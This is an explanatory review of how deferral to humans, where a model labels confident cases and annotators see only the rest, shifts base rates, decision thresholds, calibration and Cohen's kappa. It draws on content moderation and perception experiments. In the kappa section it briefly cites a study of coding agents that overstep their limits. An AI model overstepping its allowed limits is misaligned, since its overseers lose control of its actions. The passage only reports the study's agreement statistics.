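# Deskilling and calibration drift among annotators who only see what automation rejects

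## How automation decides which cases people see

Annotators label data, for example by marking a video as clickbait or an X-ray as showing a fracture. Companies and researchers use the labels to train and check AI models. When people do all the labelling, annotators see every case that arrives, known as the full stream. In many systems, a model now labels first and people see only the cases it scores with low confidence, known as the deferred queue. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, calls this the dominant way of combining language models with human annotators and cites one scheme that cut costs by 50 to 96%. Researchers know far less about how months of this work affect annotators, because few studies have followed people who see only deferred cases.

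*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that labels about 200,000 videos a day. To detect clickbait, for example, a model uses a video's frames, title and speech transcript to estimate the probability that it breaks the rules. Engineers set two cut-offs on that probability, say 0.1 and 0.9 (invented figures). Above 0.9 the system records a violation, and below 0.1 it records a clean video, in both cases without human review. Videos in between go to an annotator, who watches them and applies the written guideline. If the annotator's label matches the model's, the label stands. If they differ, a second annotator votes and the majority wins.

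The cut-offs determine how much work is left for people. For sexually suggestive videos, Chen and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs and looked for the pair that let the model handle the most videos while keeping overall label quality at least as good as that of people working alone. In that test, the model could handle 38% of the videos. In use, the system has cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions.

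*HyPAC* (2026) sets out a more formal way to place a cut-off. Using items set aside for tuning, the procedure estimates the error for each candidate cut-off at a chosen level of statistical confidence. It then picks the cut-off that gives the model the most items while keeping the estimated error under a fixed limit. Items more uncertain than the cut-off go to a human expert. The procedure also uses the expert's labels to count the model's errors, so if the expert's standards changed, what counts as an error would change too.

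At TikTok, annotators' labels help to train smaller models that moderate the platform in real time, and they feed estimates of how common each kind of violation is. The labels do not take videos down by themselves. Quality staff also re-check a sample of the automatic labels, at the same rate as they re-check human ones. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a similar loop in content moderation generally, in which the posts that people review become the training data for the next model. A change in the annotators' standards would therefore affect much more than the videos they review. Chen and colleagues measured label quality, labour and cost, but did not track the annotators' judgement over time.

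In machine learning, a model "rejects" a video when it produces no label for it, unlike a moderator, who rejects a video by removing it. A video the model rejects may be harmless. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to work from 1970 and gives two reasons for rejecting a case. The case may be ambiguous, because positives and negatives look alike in that region of the data, or it may be novel, too unlike anything in the training set for the model's answer to be reliable. A cut-off on the model's score mainly guards against ambiguity. A new style of clickbait could still score 0.03, and then no annotator would see it unless it fell into the quality sample.

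### Three kinds of queue

TikTok's annotators get the uncertain middle band. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studies deferral in a wildlife project where people also get the uncertain cases. About seven in ten pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti are empty, and a model separates these from the pictures with animals. With cut-offs that sent 1% of pictures to people, the monthly human workload would fall from about 109,000 pictures to about 1,000, and from about 302 hours to about 3. The pictures sent to people were harder for the model, which would have been right on only 57.7% of them, compared with 97.8% of those it kept.

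People see a different set of cases when automation removes only those it confidently labels negative. Volunteers who name the species in the Serengeti pictures are in roughly this position once the empty frames are gone. Radiologists would be too if software cleared the plainly normal mammograms, and they would still see the obvious cancers.

Some systems send people only the cases that a model flags. For example, moderators may have to confirm each post that a model has marked as hate speech. They see plenty of clear violations and the model's false alarms, but never the violations it missed.

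Results from one kind of human review may not carry over to another, because reviewers see different cases. Annotators who see only cases with mid-range model scores get no clear examples of either class. Readers who see everything except the confident negatives still have obvious positives for comparison. Moderators who review flagged posts may find that agreeing with the machine is nearly always correct.

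### What can change in a rater

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in a set that are truly positive. If three in ten Serengeti pictures contain an animal, the base rate of animals is 30%. It depends only on the cases in the set, so it is the same whoever judges them.

Two other quantities do describe the person, and a plain count of errors mixes them up. The decision threshold is how much evidence a rater demands before answering "positive"; signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, calls it the criterion. The sensitivity index, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the rater can tell positives from negatives, wherever the threshold sits. Let H be the share of true positives that the rater catches and F the share of true negatives that the rater wrongly calls positive. The standard model treats the evidence from each class as a bell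 curve of the same width, and then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Take an annotator who catches 84% of clickbait and wrongly marks 16% of harmless videos. Her d′ is about 2 and her criterion about 0. A colleague catches only 69% but wrongly marks just 7%. His d′ is also about 2, while his criterion is about 0.5. He is as able as she is and simply wants more evidence.

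Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an annotator calls a hundred videos "70% likely to be clickbait" and about seventy are, she is well calibrated at that level. An annotator can have a high d′ and poor calibration, for instance if she ranks the videos correctly but states every probability too high.

Drift is a change over time in how a rater would judge the same case. For example, an annotator might allow a thumbnail in March that she would mark as misleading in June. Deskilling is narrower and means a lasting fall in a person's unaided ability. After years of assisted reading, for instance, a radiologist might miss fractures she once caught, even when she is rested and the software is off. A shift in a rater's threshold counts as drift but leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged, while deskilling causes a lasting drop in d′.

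Drift can be quick. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports that, in a well-known set of image labels, nine annotators who had passed the attention checks still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of a session. Neither group was working through a deferred queue, so these figures show how unsteady raters can be even when no machine selects their cases. The radiologists' specificity may have fallen because they became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or only because they became more inclined to say "cancer".

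Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. For example, an annotator about to choose "harmless" finds "clickbait" already ticked and leaves it. This can happen only when the annotator sees a suggestion, and a queue of deferred cases may not show one. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) describe a tool at Meta that ticks the model's preferred answers in advance, and they warn that annotators may rely on it too much. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which people adopted a language model's suggestions so readily that the mix of labels shifted towards the model's own. The tasks were subjective and had no agreed right answer, so the result is stronger evidence that the suggestions influenced people than that they made people's judgements worse.

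Automation complacency is checking a machine's output too little because it is usually right. A quality reviewer who has confirmed several hundred automatic labels in a row may approve the next one without watching the video to the end.

### The assumption that deferral leaves judgement alone

Selective prediction is the general name for arrangements in which a model withholds its answer on some cases. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced, also takes account of who will answer instead. In the older approach, rejection learning, the training procedure charges a fixed price γ for every case the model passes on. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed price with the person's own expected error on that case:

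- rejection learning: total cost = errors on the cases the model keeps + γ × number of cases passed on
- learning to defer: total cost = errors on the cases the model keeps + the person's errors on the cases passed on

Rejection learning and learning to defer would give the same result if the person were equally reliable on every case, but people are not. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even worse at it. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, while learning to defer would let the model keep them despite its uncertainty.

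The ideal rule passes a case to an annotator who is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model is right on 70% of cases of a certain kind, the rule sends them to an annotator who would be right on 80% but leaves them with the model if the annotator would be right on only 65%. The cases passed on need not fall within one range of model scores, because the rule depends on the annotator's strengths as well as the model's uncertainty. The rule is also designed around the annotator's accuracy, so it sends the wrong cases if that accuracy changes once the system is running.

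*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes a deferring system as three functions: a model f, a person h, and a policy g that picks between them. For a case x, the system's answer is f(x) when g(x) = 0 and h(x) when g(x) = 1. Writing the person's answer as h(x) assumes that it depends only on the case, so a person judges a deferred case exactly as they would have with no machine involved. Most work on learning to defer makes this assumption.

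That combines two claims. The annotator's answer must not depend on the machine having passed the video on, or on which other videos are in the queue. Palomba and colleagues state something close to the second claim in a footnote, as the standard condition in causal inference that treating one unit does not affect another's outcome. They leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

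Designers make this assumption for a practical reason. Researchers usually collect decisions from people and from the model separately, on all the cases, and then simulate the team (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). For each case, the simulation uses either the stored human answer or the stored model answer, depending on the policy, so researchers can test any number of policies with one set of labels. Bondi and colleagues chose their cut-offs by trying every pair on a grid. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 5,151 pairs, too many to recruit a new team of annotators for each. Because real decision data were hard to obtain, Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to stand in for the human, whom their equations treat as a "fixed, unknown black-box".

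Using stored answers is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it is a weak way to predict what a working team will do, because the people who gave those answers were labelling the full stream, or a sample chosen for other reasons, and did not know of any machine.

The assumption could fail in several ways, some within minutes and some over years. Telling annotators that the machine declined to decide can change how they answer, as both Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues found in short experiments. The mix of cases may also shift the decision threshold. If half of the queue contains violations, compared with one in ten cases in the full stream, annotators may come to expect them. A borderline clip may look mild after a run of worse ones. If the system suggests a label, it can sway the annotator's answer towards that label. A queue of hard cases may also tire annotators because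 it gives them no easy ones as a break. Over months or years, annotators who rarely see clear examples might become worse at judging them. They might equally get better at hard cases through practice, and the design of a deferral system does not determine which will happen.

Some recent work no longer assumes that the human's accuracy is fixed. Mou and colleagues let it vary over a session and train the deferral policy to follow it. On an image-labelling task, this raised the whole system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a policy that did not account for time. Most of their human experts are simulated. When they replayed the recorded answers of three real annotators, the gains were similar, though the smallest was too small to tell from chance, and those annotators had given their answers with no machine choosing the images. In the simulations, a person's accuracy depends only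 on how far into the session the case comes. Mou and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Zhang and others in which accuracy depends on how much work the person has already done, so deferring many cases can tire the person. Neither model accounts for how the kind of case in the queue might change the standard the person applies to the next one.

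## Why the numbers change even if the raters do not

Deferral changes which posts annotators see, and most of the figures managers use to judge annotators depend on the posts as well as the people. A team can therefore look stricter or less accurate in the first week of a new system even if everyone on it judges each post exactly as before. These changes are mostly arithmetic, so an invented example is enough to show them.

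Suppose 10,000 posts arrive and 500 break the rules. A model scores them all, removes the 300 with the highest scores (290 of them correctly), and clears the 8,700 with the lowest scores, missing 40 violations. The remaining 1,000 posts form the deferred queue. They include 170 violations (500 − 290 − 40), so the queue's base rate is 17%, compared with 5% in the full stream.

A deferred queue does not always have the higher base rate. If engineers lowered the upper cut-off so that the model removed another 100 posts, 90 of them violations, the queue would shrink to 900 posts with 80 violations, a base rate of about 9%. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral on recorded mammograms from Germany, with software deciding the exams it confidently classed as normal or as cancer. Cancer was about as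 common in the exams left for radiologists as in the whole screened population. Designers therefore have to measure each queue's base rate, and measure it again whenever they move a cut-off.

### What the same evidence means in a different queue

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence points to a violation. It is the share of violations that show the evidence, divided by the share of harmless posts that show it. A hostile phrase that appears in 50% of violations and 10% of harmless posts has a likelihood ratio of 5. Bayes' rule then gives the odds, meaning the number of violations for each harmless post:

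odds after seeing the phrase = odds before × likelihood ratio

- full stream: (500 / 9,500) × 5 ≈ 0.26, a probability of 21%
- deferred queue: (170 / 830) × 5 ≈ 1.02, a probability of 51%

Counting posts gives the same answer. The phrase appears in 250 violations and 950 harmless posts in the full stream, compared with 85 violations and 83 harmless posts in the queue.

The model defers 34% of violations (170 of 500) but only 8.7% of harmless posts (830 of 9,500), so a post's presence in the queue is itself evidence of a violation, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Whatever the other evidence about a post, being in the queue multiplies the odds that it is a violation by this factor, which adds about 1.36 to the log-odds.

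An annotator who learned the work on the full stream, and still assumes that 5% of posts are violations, will say "21% likely" about posts of which 51% are violations. When she says 10%, the true figure is 30%, and when she says 50%, it is 80%. She is miscalibrated from her first day on the queue, although she reads posts as well as before. Practice will not correct this unless someone tells her the new base rate or which of her answers were right.

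### When the rater and the machine use the same evidence

The calculation assumes that the annotator's evidence is independent of the model's score, given whether the post is a violation. The phrase must be as common in deferred violations as in other violations, and as common in deferred harmless posts as in other harmless posts. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) makes this assumption in its analysis of people who work with alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the person and the automatic monitor as partly correlated, which seems closer to content moderation, where the model and the annotator often work from the same text.

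Suppose the model also uses the hostile phrase. It has already cleared most harmless posts that lack the phrase, so the harmless posts left in the queue contain it unusually often. If the phrase now appears in 60% of the queue's violations (102 posts) and 40% of its harmless posts (332), its likelihood ratio has dropped from 5 to 1.5, and a post containing it has a 24% chance of being a violation (102 out of 434). An annotator who had adjusted to the new base rate but still gave the phrase its old weight would estimate 51%, which is far too high, while one who had adjusted nothing would estimate 21% and be nearly right by luck. The size and even the direction of an unadjusted annotator's error therefore depend on how much of her evidence the model has already used.

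Medicine has the same problem when one test follows another. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* that if two tests tend to err together, the second test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the first test's result. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a bowel-cancer test that caught nine of ten cancers. Using it twice would catch 99% if the repeat tests were independent, but the review describes a positive correlation as more plausible, which would mean the second test adds less.

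People seem to be bad at accounting for this overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists ignored the dependence between their own information and an AI's prediction. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and their performance did not improve on average. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that a person who treats overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than without it. In both cases people receive a prediction or recommendation, whereas an annotator working through a deferred queue may know only that the model did not settle the post. That signal is weaker, but the annotator can make the same mistake with it.

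### How far the best threshold moves

Most annotators do not state probabilities. They choose between "violation" and "harmless", and for them the base rate matters through the decision threshold. In the standard model, the centres of the two bell curves lie d′ apart. If zero is the midpoint between them, evidence of strength x has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x). Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best rule from Bayes' rule: answer "violation" when the odds of a violation exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best threshold, measured from the midpoint:

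c* = ln[((1 − p) / p) × cost ratio] / d′

Here p is the base rate, and the cost ratio is the cost of marking a harmless post as a violation divided by the cost of missing a violation.

For an annotator who has a d′ of 1.5 and weighs misses and false alarms equally, the optimal threshold c* is 1.96 in the full stream and 1.06 in the queue. If she kept the old threshold in the queue, she would catch only 19 of the 170 violations and wrongly mark about 3 harmless posts, for a total of 154 errors. At 1.06 she would catch 64 and wrongly mark 29, for 135 errors. Annotators should therefore loosen their threshold somewhat after moving to a deferred queue, and a manager who trained them not to would increase the number of errors.

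Both thresholds look very strict because the example treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were five times as bad, c* would be 0.89 in the full stream and −0.02 in the queue. The thresholds would still be 0.91 apart, because the change shifts both by the same amount.

Meyer and Kuchar's formula for alarms works the same way, but uses the probability of a real signal given the machine's output instead of the base rate. In their worked case, the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The person's best threshold is −0.69 without an alarm system, −1.32 when the alarm sounds and 0.31 when it stays silent. Meyer and Kuchar note that people in experiments usually move their thresholds less than this.

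How much the numbers change also depends on which posts the raters see. The same model and the same 10,000 posts give very different figures when raters see everything except the confident negatives than when they see only the posts the model would have removed.

| What people see | Posts | Violations | Base rate | Chance of a violation at a likelihood ratio of 5 | Best threshold (d′ = 1.5, equal costs) |
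|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 21% | 1.96 |
| Uncertain middle band | 1,000 | 170 | 17% | 51% | 1.06 |
| All but the confident negatives | 1,300 | 460 | 35% | 73% | 0.40 |
| Only the flagged posts | 300 | 290 | 97% | 99% | −2.24 |

The last two columns again assume independence. A reviewer of flagged posts who always agreed with the model would make ten errors in 300, so it would be hard to tell from her error rate whether she was reading the posts.

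An annotator who adapts to the queue's base rate puts some of the model's information into her label. If engineers then combine that label with the model's score as if the two were independent, they count that information twice.

### Why agreement between raters misleads

Many teams give some posts to two annotators and track how often their labels match. Some matches happen by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for them:

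κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of posts on which the two raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of violations and correctly pass 90% of harmless posts, and their errors are independent. *Inter-Rater Reliability* (Gwet, 2002) gives the formulas for turning such figures into an expected kappa. In the full stream, the two agree on 81% of posts, but chance alone would give 77%, so kappa is 0.20. In the deferred queue, if its posts are no harder, they agree on 80% and chance would give 66%, so kappa doubles to 0.40. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) gives a common rule of thumb that values below about 0.40 are poor and those from there to 0.75 are fair to good,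 so the team would reach the edge of "fair" without anyone improving.

The reason is easier to see in the algebra. For two equally good, independent raters,

κ = p(1 − p) J² / [m(1 − m)]

where m is the share of posts that each rater marks as violations and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.7 in both settings. In the full stream, though, 70% of the posts that an annotator marks are false alarms, and two people's independent false alarms seldom fall on the same post. In the queue only 38% of the marked posts are false alarms.

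Deferred posts may well be harder to judge than average. If each annotator catches only 65% of the violations among them and correctly passes 75% of the harmless posts, kappa falls to 0.10.

| | Full stream | Queue, equally hard | Queue, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Share of posts marked as violations | 13.5% | 21.9% | 31.8% |
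| Share of marked posts that are violations | 30% | 62% | 35% |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 80% | 61% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Kappa varies just as widely in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a study in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, both answering "yes" for 52 and "no" for one. Kappa was 0.18. If the agreements had been split 27 and 26, with the same seven disagreements, it would have been 0.77. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, kappa between a language model and human annotators was 0.85 for one kind of violation and slightly below zero for two others. The paper attributes most of the negative values to the rarity of those violations.

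Other measures help only in part. Gwet's AC₁ statistic corrects for chance differently. In the invented example, it falls from 0.76 to 0.69 between the full stream and the equally hard queue, while kappa doubles, so a manager could report either a gain or a loss. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends either J or the average of sensitivity and specificity for choosing automated judges. Neither depends on the base rate, but both require known answers, and J would still drop from 0.7 to 0.4 in the harder queue.

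Kappa can also make raters look more accurate than they are. Banerjee and colleagues point out that raters are most likely to misclassify cases near the boundary, so their errors are not independent. Two annotators who misread the same sarcastic posts will agree and both be wrong. A queue of borderline posts may produce many such shared errors, so the figure of 0.10 could be too low. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, advise measuring reliability on cases distributed like those in the intended use. For a deferral system, that means measuring it on the queue, because a kappa from training on the full stream is not a valid baseline for the queue.

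### A changed case mix or a changed rater

Deferred cases tend to be harder for people too. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image models with people who had labelled the same 10,000 small photographs, about 50 people per image. The annotators were split on 85% of the images where the models disagreed and on 60% of those where the models were unanimous. One dissenting vote counts as a split, so these percentages overstate the conflict. On a finer scale, where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split across all categories, disagreement averaged 0.075 over the whole set and 0.057 over the images that the models scored with more than 95% average confidence. That implies about 0.17 for the rest, or three times as much. The annotators had labelled every image, not just those a machine selected, so the comparison isolates the effect of the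 case mix. They were also split on many images where the models agreed, so many images that people find ambiguous would never reach a deferred queue.

A harder mix of items can make an annotator look less skilled. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 across all items has a d′ of about 2.1. If those rates are 0.65 and 0.75 on the items the model defers, her d′ there is about 1.1. A manager who compared the two would see her measured ability cut in half and might suspect deskilling. But she could produce both results on the same day, by catching 88% of the violations that the model settles by itself and 65% of those it defers.

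The share of posts she marks also doesn't show whether she has changed. In the harder queue, she marks 31.8% without having changed. She would mark almost the same share, 31.9%, if the queue were no harder than the full stream but she had lowered her threshold, so that she caught 90% of violations and correctly passed only 80% of harmless posts. Her d′ would still be 2.1.

Totals from the queue combine any change in the mix of posts with any drift in the annotator. Separating the two requires repeated judgements of the same posts, for example through anchor items, which are posts with known answers mixed into the work. Even then, a changed answer is not always a mistake. A post with evidence of strength 1.5 is below the best threshold for the full stream but above the best one for the queue, so an annotator who adapts correctly will pass it in the stream and mark it in the queue.

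## How a changed base rate moves a rater's threshold

When a deferred queue has a higher proportion of violations than the full stream, the best threshold for flagging an item is looser. In psychology experiments where the base rate changes, people who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to adjust their threshold to suit the new rate. People who get no feedback often keep their old threshold, and in some experiments they moved it in the opposite direction.

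### Missing what is rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

People miss rare targets mostly because they demand more evidence before saying "yes", not because they see them less well. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition with targets in 40 to 60% of displays to one with targets in 1 to 30%. At the lower base rate, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish targets from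 non-targets, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, possibly because striking results were easier to publish, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift seems reliable, since Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future studies of this kind to find a stricter threshold at the low base rate.

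The shift also grew with the gap between the two base rates, by about 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. In the invented example of 10,000 posts, the full stream (5% violations) is 45 points below an even split and the deferred queue (17%) is 33 points below. If the same slope applied to moderation, annotators' thresholds in the two settings would differ by about 0.65 standard deviations (12 × 0.054). This estimate is rough because most of the low-prevalence conditions had base rates of 2 to 5% and few were above 10%. That makes it hard to tell whether people's thresholds change linearly with the base rate or follow the log-odds, as an ideal rater's would. An ideal rater's threshold would move almost four times as far between 5% and 2% as between 30% and 25%.

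In search tasks, people also decide when to stop looking, and they stop sooner when targets are rare. This matters much more for a moderator who has to find one bad frame in a ten-minute video than for one who judges a single thumbnail. A queue with more violations should make the video moderator search longer.

Each kind of target also has its own base rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A deferred queue could therefore be full of violations and still contain a kind that annotators usually miss, such as a new scam that appears once in a thousand posts.

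### Widening a category whose members have become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite shift. In the first of their seven experiments, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared alone for half a second, and the students pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps and stayed at 6% from dot 351 on. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

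By the last 200 dots, students in the second group were calling some dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. The first group's answers barely changed. Levari and colleagues named the effect "prevalence-induced concept change", meaning that people widen a category when its members become rare.

The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. Instructing students to answer consistently did not reduce it. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made the effect smaller but did not remove it. Just reminding annotators to apply the same standard as last month would probably do little.

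Levari and colleagues also tested judgements with less clear boundaries. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students began to call more neutral faces threatening. In another experiment, 84 students approved or rejected short proposals for scientific studies. After the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The task is fairly close to content moderation, because they judged short texts against an imprecise standard. However, the students had no written guideline, and each judged only 240 proposals.

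In all of these experiments the category became rarer, whereas violations usually become more common when an annotator sees only a deferred queue. Levari and colleagues tested a rising base rate once, with 22 students. Blue dots made up 6% of the first 200 dots and 50% from dot 351 onwards. By the end, students were less likely to call a borderline dot blue. An annotator who reacted the same way would start passing borderline posts she used to mark, even though the higher base rate gave her reason to mark more of them. But the evidence for a shift in this direction is one small experiment with coloured dots.

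### Why feedback changes the direction

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots. Online participants judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without, and the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Among the 51 people analysed, thresholds for "blue" became stricter with feedback and looser without it, while d′ hardly changed. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback half first did not loosen their thresholds in the half without it.

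Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady but monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Take a rater who catches 80% of positives and wrongly marks 20% of negatives. In 100 cases with a base rate of 50%, she says "yes" 50 times, with ten misses and ten false alarms. If the base rate drops to 10%, she says "yes" only 26 times, and 18 of her 20 errors are false alarms. Without feedback, she can notice only that she says "yes" less often, so she may conclude that she has become too strict and loosen her threshold. With feedback, she sees that nearly all her mistakes are false alarms and tightens it.

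The same reasoning applies in reverse when the base rate rises. The annotator in the earlier kappa example marks 13.5% of posts in the full stream and would mark 21.9% in an equally hard deferred queue. If she noticed the increase and tightened her threshold until she again marked 13.5%, she would miss about 64 of the queue's 170 violations instead of 34, but would wrongly mark 29 harmless posts instead of 83. Whether the change did harm would depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

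In visual search, however, people become stricter when targets are rare even if they get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback on every answer than with none, with a wide uncertainty interval (0.08 to 1.86). Since the overall average was 1.80, a shift of roughly 0.8 or more must remain without feedback. The tasks may differ because some targets are clearer than others. People who are sure whether each bag contains a gun can tell from their own answers that guns are rare, but if they are unsure what counts as blue, they can't tell whether blue dots have become rare or their standard has moved.

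If that explanation is right, annotators in a deferred queue may be especially prone to concept change, because the machine has removed the clear cases that would have shown them how common violations are. No one seems to have tested this.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 experts, mostly medical technologists, to identify images of blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each half, blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the rest. With feedback, both groups became stricter when blast cells became rarer. Without it, neither group's threshold changed reliably. Among novices who began without feedback, the threshold went from 0.04 to −0.09, a slight loosening that could easily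 be chance.

The results for blast cells suggest that raters who get no feedback on realistic material may fail to adjust, rather than move the wrong way. The 2021 paper cites a study of fingerprint examiners with a similar result. Telling people the base rate can also make them adjust, even without feedback. In an earlier experiment with the same cell images, researchers told novices and experts the base rate but not whether their answers were right, and both groups became stricter when blast cells were rare.

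### How long a shift outlasts its cause

About half the participants in the blast-cell experiment did the half with feedback first. Its last 240 images had a base rate of 20%, and participants then went straight on to images with a base rate of 50% and no feedback. An annotator goes through much the same change when she trains on the full stream, where supervisors correct her, and then works unsupervised on a queue with more violations.

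The novices who made this move did not adjust their threshold, which averaged 0.89 over the first 120 images without feedback, compared with 0.04 for novices who saw the same mix with no feedback beforehand. It was 0.83 in the first 60 images and 0.91 in the last 60, so they showed no sign of noticing that blast cells had become more common. A rater with a d′ of 0.7, roughly the novices' level, catches about 64% of positives at a threshold of zero but only 29% at 0.89. The experts also stayed strict, at 0.55. Experts who began without feedback were already at 0.37, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blast cells at work.

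That experiment took about an hour at most. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) followed people for up to six days on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete to label medical images. The 803 participants made over 300,000 judgements about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. They worked in blocks of 80 images and could do up to four blocks a day. In each block, either 20% or 50% of the images were melanomas, and participants either received feedback or did not.

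Wolfe compared 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people were stricter in the next block, whatever that block contained. After a block with feedback and many melanomas, they were looser. These effects were small to medium, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one.

The shifts did not fade over the period Wolfe could observe. They were as large in the second 40 images of the next block as in the first 40, although earlier work on visual search had suggested that thresholds depend on only the last two or three dozen cases. They also did not reliably shrink as the time between blocks increased. When Wolfe kept only pairs of blocks more than two hours apart, some of them by days, the pattern was somewhat weaker but remained. More than half of all pairs were no more than 15 minutes apart,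 so the evidence for a shift that lasts several days is more limited than the size of the study suggests.

If labelling work is similar, an annotator's threshold may depend more on the mix of posts in her last training session with feedback than on the posts she saw yesterday. Engineers could then change the queue's base rate several times while she kept applying the threshold from that session. But Wolfe tested only the next block of 80 images, and an annotator may label thousands of posts between training sessions.

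### Whether experience protects

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, ran three online experiments with about 800 security professionals whose jobs include checking identity documents, including police officers, guards and bar staff, and a larger number of people from the general public. Participants compared 100 photo IDs, each with a picture or video of the person presenting it. The ID belonged to someone else in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases, depending on the group.

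People accepted more of the fake IDs when fakes were rare, and rejected more of the genuine IDs when genuine ones were rare. Feedback made the shift larger. Professionals showed the same pattern as non-professionals, and bar staff, who probably see more fake IDs than border officers do, had no clear advantage. Among 403 professionals who checked IDs in their current jobs, neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many fakes they accepted. Those who used digital aids at work accepted fakes at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than those who didn't. This is a correlation, and the aids ranged from tools for checking watermarks to automatic face matching, so it is weak evidence that the aids had harmed anyone's skill.

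Participants' d′ was also somewhat lower when one kind of ID was rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change of this sort across visual-search studies, so the drop may be specific to comparing faces. Still, a fall in d′ after a change in base rate does not necessarily mean that annotators working on a deferred queue have lost skill.

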